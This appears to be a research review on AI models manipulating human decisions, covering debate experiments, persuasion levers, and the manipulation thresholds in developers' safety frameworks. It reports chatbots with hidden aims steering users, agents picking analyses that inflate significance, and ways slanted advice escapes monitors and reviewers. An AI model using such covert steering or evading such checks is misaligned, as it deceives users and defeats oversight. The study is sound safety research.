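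None of the aids clearly helped people notice the manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and people with an aid didn't report seeing more manipulation afterwards than people without one. Flags may be a poor measure of what the alert groups noticed, because someone who has just been alerted to a reply has little reason to flag it. But that wouldn't explain why these groups' later ratings of manipulation were no higher.

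The monitor made many mistakes. In the group with dismissible alerts, it flagged on average about 8.7 of the 10 replies scripted to be manipulative and 4.1 of the other 18, so roughly a third of its alerts were false. The group that had to write a reply got 3.8 false alerts per person. These counts assume that replies were manipulative exactly when the script called for it, which is only approximately right. Two people who checked a sample found manipulation in 2% of the replies that weren't supposed to contain any, so most of the false alerts were probably mistakes by the monitor.

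Following a suggestion also wasn't always a bad decision, since a participant who accepted a sensible idea after a compliment counted as having complied. The clearest case of harm was a hotel that the chatbot promoted even though it had lower ratings and cost more than its rival. Half of the people without an aid chose it, compared with 13% of those with dismissible alerts. It is unclear from the published results whether the alerts also made people reject good suggestions in the chatbot's ordinary replies, which one would need to know before giving the alerts to everyone.

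### Giving evaluators an opposing argument

Evaluators often have to judge answers they can't check themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and criticise each other's arguments before a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

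In early experiments, debate helped human judges answer questions more accurately. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges about a passage they couldn't see, while human debaters could quote from it. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

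Consultancy fails partly because the evaluator sees only what the consultant chooses to show. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in the 2023 human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in Khan and colleagues' study agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

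Two later projects asked people to judge claims about the world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people assess claims about COVID-19 with GPT-4o. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Both teams recorded the judges' answers before and after:

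| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments, and consultancy did not. However, the final accuracy of 57.6% in the second experiment is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the improvement reflects a low starting point. A vote among several judges who had read debates raised accuracy to 62.5%. Group discussion did not raise it further.

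Judges' accuracy in consultancy depends greatly on whether the consultant is right, which the averages don't show. When the subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report are combined, judges ended up with the correct answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. When judges started with the correct answer and a wrong consultant argued against it, about half of them gave it up.

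Debate's 70% is therefore better than what people achieve with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but worse than what they achieve with one who is nearly always right. On these figures, the two are equal when the consultant is wrong about 30% of the time:

(84 − 70) ÷ (84 − 37) = 0.30.

This is only a rough guide, since people would probably defer more to a consultant they knew to be reliable. But it suggests that debate is worth using mainly when there is a substantial chance that a single consultant is wrong or is steering people.

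An experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits this pattern. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three questions out of four. The half who read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it finished with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable difference.

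Reading both arguments made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong. But the researchers found no sign that it helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Reading both arguments may have worked much like a general warning, making people defer less to the model whether it was right or wrong.

Debate also leaves room for steering through presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. The researchers told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story, then rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side, whichever side was right, by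 8.6 percentage points (margin of error about 6). The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style would probably have less effect.

### When there is nothing false to flag

The agent in Anthropic's coin-flip trial made an honest case for one of two defensible options. A fact-checker would have found nothing to correct, and DISARM would have had no manipulative tactic to flag. AI Watchdog's test for brand bias might do slightly better, because it flags replies that spend several sentences on one option and one sentence on the other. But it can't compare an option with one the reply never mentions, and it would also flag replies in which one option deserves more space.

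Checking the finished work may not help either. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) studied AI agents that reanalysed data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. The agents had to make choices such as how to count employees. They picked a given option at least twice as often, and sometimes more than 12 times as often, when it produced the most statistically significant result. Yet two advanced AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses to be methodologically sound. Each choice may have been acceptable by itself, and the problem was visible only when the researchers compared the agents' choices with the alternatives.

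A general warning could still help by leading people to ask what the adviser has left out. Few seem to do this unprompted. Even DISARM users, who knew the chatbot might be manipulating them, asked for another perspective or a more balanced view in only 5.5% of messages.

Another option is to ask people for their own view before they see the AI's advice. This gives them something to compare the advice with and leaves a record if they change their minds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that making people commit to a judgement first has reduced over-reliance on AI in some one-off decisions, but similar techniques failed in a study of psychiatric risk assessments. Committing first is weak protection against a persuasive adviser. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, all the judges recorded their answers first, yet half of those who started out right still gave way when a consultant wrongly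 disagreed. It also does little for people who have no view yet, which was probably true of many analysts in the coin-flip trial.

Presenting the best case for each option looks more promising, because it supplies the missing argument without anyone having to detect the slant. The debate experiments can't show how well this would work for the analysts, since the debate questions had correct answers, unlike the analysts' choices. To test it, researchers would need to check whether the agent's coin flip still predicted which option people chose. A model that favors one option might also write a better case for it, and the detective story results suggest that readers would respond to the difference.

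In a data analysis, the agent could avoid some covert steering by running both options and reporting the results. But the analyst still has to know which alternatives to ask for, and if the agent chooses them, it can leave out an important one.

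## Does misleading people require an autonomous model?

An AI agent that runs an analysis can mislead people by leaving out an alternative that nobody thinks to ask for. A chatbot that runs no analysis can still talk someone into a bad choice. This difference matters when developers decide which models to treat as dangerous. Some safety tests measure autonomy, for instance by checking whether a model can finish a large software project without help. If a model can distort people's decisions before it can finish such a project, a developer who relied on that test would miss the risk.

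### What the models had to do

The main experiments differ a great deal in the model they used, what it did and how long people spent with it:

| Experiment | Model | What the model did | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | GPT-3 | Suggested text | One post of at least five sentences |
| Fisher and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Talked | One conversation per task |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Wrote an argument or a program | 3 or 10 minutes of checking |
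| Sabour and colleagues | GPT-4o | Talked | At least ten turns per decision |
| Greubel and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Talked | Up to ten messages, usually one |
| Velez and colleagues | Custom-built chatbot | Talked | Eight weeks |
| Barrit and colleagues | Conversational AI | Talked | About 11 decisions per physician |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Claude Code | Analysed data and talked | About an hour |

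Only the analysts' agent needed tools, because it had to work on the cooperative's data. In the other experiments, the model influenced people through text alone. GPT-3 did little more than continue the sentences people were writing. Most of the investors sent the fund chatbot only one message, yet its bad advice made them 29 percentage points less likely to choose the better fund.

A model therefore doesn't need autonomy to steer one person once. But the experiments can't show that autonomy makes no difference, because none of them compared more and less autonomous models on the same task. The researchers also did some of the work that a model acting alone would have to do itself. In every experiment they recruited the participants and gave them a reason to use the model, and in most they also chose the target.

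### What makes a model more persuasive

Autonomy tests could still give a rough warning if persuasiveness rose in step with general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides the best evidence on this. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the user:

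| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, compared with an earlier one | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. By the researchers' estimate of the effect of model size, matching that 3.5-point gain with a larger model would take about 160 times as much computation (10<sup>3.5/1.59</sup>), though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anything from about 40 to 1,900 times. Even a 40-fold increase is much larger than the difference between most successive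 models.

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no clear effect. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, though both were probably much larger than GPT-4o.

Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o can't show that only persuasiveness increased, because the later post-training may have improved other abilities too. The experiments with instructions and reward models are better evidence. Telling a model to use facts and evidence changes how it argues but not its abilities.

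The reward model predicted how much each reply would change the user's opinion. In the experiment with open models, the language model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on users' opinions from about 6 points to about 9. Llama then matched or beat the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. Selecting replies for persuasiveness wouldn't help Llama finish a software project, so a developer could increase a model's influence this way without increasing its autonomy.

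The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That goes a little beyond what they tested, because although the model writing the replies was small, the reward model choosing among them was a specially trained version of GPT-4o. It is not yet known whether a small reward model would choose as well.

Personalisation helped very little, adding no more than one point with any method the researchers tried. This is evidence against the idea that a model must build a detailed picture of each person to be persuasive, which might have been one reason to expect autonomy to matter. Conversation wasn't essential either, since a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of talking to the same model.

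### More claims and more false ones

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions that produced more factual claims tended to change opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Telling the model to appeal to the user's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims accurate. But the more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the later version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The later version's overall share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the earlier version's.

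The researchers then estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average set-up. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average set-up.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones. When all the models had the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on how developers train and instruct a model. Developers could watch for this loss by checking facts, but that wouldn't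 catch a model that persuades with true statements.

These experiments tested only open persuasion. They show that persuasiveness can grow separately from autonomy, but not whether the ability to hide an aim grows in the same way. Giving users a lot of information might also be harder for a covert persuader, unless they have asked for advice on the same subject it is trying to influence them on.

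### From one person to an institution

Talking a shopper into the wrong fitness tracker is much easier than getting a government agency to approve an unsafe drug. To get the drug approved by itself, a model would need to keep the same aim for months, find out who makes the decision, give the agency's physicians, statisticians and managers consistent accounts, and behave well whenever someone checked its work. These abilities may well grow with autonomy. If so, the chat experiments measure only a small part of what a model needs to cause serious harm, and an autonomy test might give a reasonable warning of the rest.

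The risk of discovery strengthens this argument. In the purchase scenarios, about 13% of people said without being asked that they suspected the adviser with a hidden aim. If each conversation carried that risk independently, the chance that at least one of 20 people would become suspicious would be 94% (1 − 0.87<sup>20</sup>). One suspicious official might be enough to start an inquiry. A model that could tell when someone was checking, or who was likely to notice, would have a much better chance of continuing. However, none of the 50 analysts guessed that someone had chosen their agent's position, so the risk may be far lower when the advice is honest and well argued.

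Some of these requirements don't need autonomy, however. The small chatbot that learned to mislead only certain users picked its targets without any long-term plan. Consistency can also come from many people using the same model. Suppose that the five members of a committee each ask a chatbot for advice before voting, and that each would choose the worse option 30% of the time after neutral advice and 60% of the time after slanted advice. If they vote independently, the chance of a bad outcome depends on the committee's rules:

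| Votes needed to adopt the worse option | Neutral advice | Slanted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 68% |
| All five | 0.2% | 8% |

The slant makes a bad majority decision four times as likely, even though the chatbot never planned anything and treated each conversation separately. Requiring all five votes protects much better against a bad decision. Real committees discuss their decisions, which could help if one member has independent information but may do little if they all repeat the same arguments.

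People can supply what a model lacks in autonomy. A company that wants to sell a bad investment already has a lasting aim and a list of customers, and it can give every copy of its chatbot the same instructions. The case for waiting until models are autonomous is therefore much weaker when people deliberately misuse them than when models pursue their own aims.

Autonomy also changes how a model can influence a decision. A chatbot has to persuade an analyst to measure productivity a certain way, whereas an agent doing the analysis can measure it that way itself. Suppose an analysis involves ten choices, each of which can move the estimate by half a percentage point. If an agent made all ten choices so that they moved the estimate in the same direction, the estimate would move by five points, even though a reviewer might find each choice too small to question. The agent would not need to be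 unusually persuasive, because the analyst might never hear about most of the choices.

A persuasion test would miss much of this, just as an autonomy test would miss the fund chatbot. None of the experiments in the table followed a model trying to get a result through several real people in an organisation, so there is no direct measure of how much autonomy that would take.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

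Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. The companies disagree on whether to include manipulation.

Google has had a separate threshold for manipulation since September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if the change is likely to add harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory, says that research on this risk is at an early stage, and gives no figure for how large a change must be to count as substantial.

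The definition doesn't require the model to work alone, so a chatbot could reach the threshold through conversation. But Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to cause harm. A different threshold covers models that act against their developers' wishes, and it depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model that slanted its advice because of its training, with no one misusing it and no attempt to escape control, doesn't fit easily under either threshold.

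For models that reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends a moderate level of protection against theft. It reasons that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, so stricter security wouldn't be worth the harm to innovation. The experiments on warnings only partly support the idea that society could defend itself. A short warning halved the effect of open political persuasion, but telling investors about the bank's bonus made little or no difference.

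### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI used to track persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and had rated recent models as "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would track risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. It would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

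The announcement doesn't specify which of the five tests persuasion failed. It may have been severity, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It could also have been speed, since opinions and savings usually change gradually. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion wasn't even among the areas OpenAI marked for further research.

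OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets capability levels for three of the risks it covers, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for the fourth, manipulation. OpenAI explains that its approach there is still exploratory, and that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

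That argument is reasonable for organised propaganda, where many accounts posting similar messages can reveal a campaign, but less convincing for slanted advice. A customer who suspects nothing has no reason to complain, and a transcript of a chatbot recommending a fund looks much the same whether or not the chatbot had a hidden aim. Testers who choose the aim themselves can measure its effect, as Greubel and colleagues did, but a company monitoring ordinary conversations doesn't know what to look for.

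OpenAI's levels for loss of control combine deception with autonomy. At the second level, a model can do the work of a human expert on long projects and also reliably evade detection. A chatbot that misled people well but couldn't complete long projects wouldn't fit that description.

Harm from bad advice is also easy to overlook because it is spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of choosing a poor pension fund by 30 percentage points, and choosing that fund costs a person $10,000. The average loss is $3,000 per user, or $3 billion across a million users. One of OpenAI's examples of severe harm is $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but losses spread across a million separate conversations might never be counted as a single incident.

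In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model and an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. Neither reason concerned persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still classified Astra under the existing framework.

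### Anthropic and the European code

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but none for persuasion. Anthropic explains in general terms that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and that it deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

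Of these thresholds, the one for misaligned AI comes closest to the argument that serious harm requires autonomy. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and deceive people. Anthropic is particularly concerned that such a system could sabotage the training of later models or manipulate the evidence about their safety.

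Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models don't tend to deceive or manipulate users, but only when a system has enough autonomy and access to reach the threshold. Such a system would have to fool evaluators, yet the models that Wen and colleagues trained could increase evaluators' mistakes with a single answer.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to always assess manipulation and three other risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. For all four risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the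 model hasn't reached. It also requires both tests of the model and monitoring after release.

OpenAI's document seems to fall short of the code's standard, because OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation and prefers monitoring to testing before release. But OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, and developers who sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their complete frameworks, which may contain more. Google's threshold is closer to the code's standard, but it would be hard to measure without a figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

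### What a useful test would measure

A test for manipulation would have to involve people, because counting a model's manipulative phrases doesn't predict how many people it will sway. The test should measure how much the model shifts people's decisions compared with a neutral adviser, and how many of those people suspect they are being manipulated.

Group size matters if a release depends on the result. With 100 people per group, the margin of error on the shift can be as large as 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 people per group. That is feasible for consumer decisions, since Greubel and colleagues had 3,700 participants, but it would be much harder with physicians.

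The test should also account for the stakes. A shift of 29 points did little harm in the fund experiment, where a bad choice cost only pennies, but the same shift in decisions about intensive care could kill people. Testers can't ethically put patients at risk, but they can use realistic simulated cases and ask experts how much harm each wrong decision would cause. For financial choices, they could pay participants enough to make checking the advice worthwhile.

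Comparing an AI adviser with a human adviser who has the same hidden aim and information would show what the AI adds. Google already defines the extra harm from misuse by comparison with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's published design for its manipulation studies includes a group that uses no AI, but not a group with a human adviser. Such a group was useful in the fund experiment, where the bank's chatbot moved investors away from the better fund by 28.5 points compared with no advice, while amateur human advisers with the same incentive moved them by 14.9 points.

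An AI as persuasive as a human could still cause more harm, because it can talk to millions of people at once and costs much less. Comparisons of human and AI advisers should therefore include how many people each could reach, as well as how strongly each influences them.

Developers also have to decide when to repeat the test. After the first release of a model, Google decides whether an updated version needs a full assessment based partly on its size and its scores on tests of general ability. It may also run shorter versions of its tests for specific dangers. These would be important for manipulation, because the later version of GPT-4o changed people's opinions by 3.5 points more than the earlier one, even though the two were about the same size.
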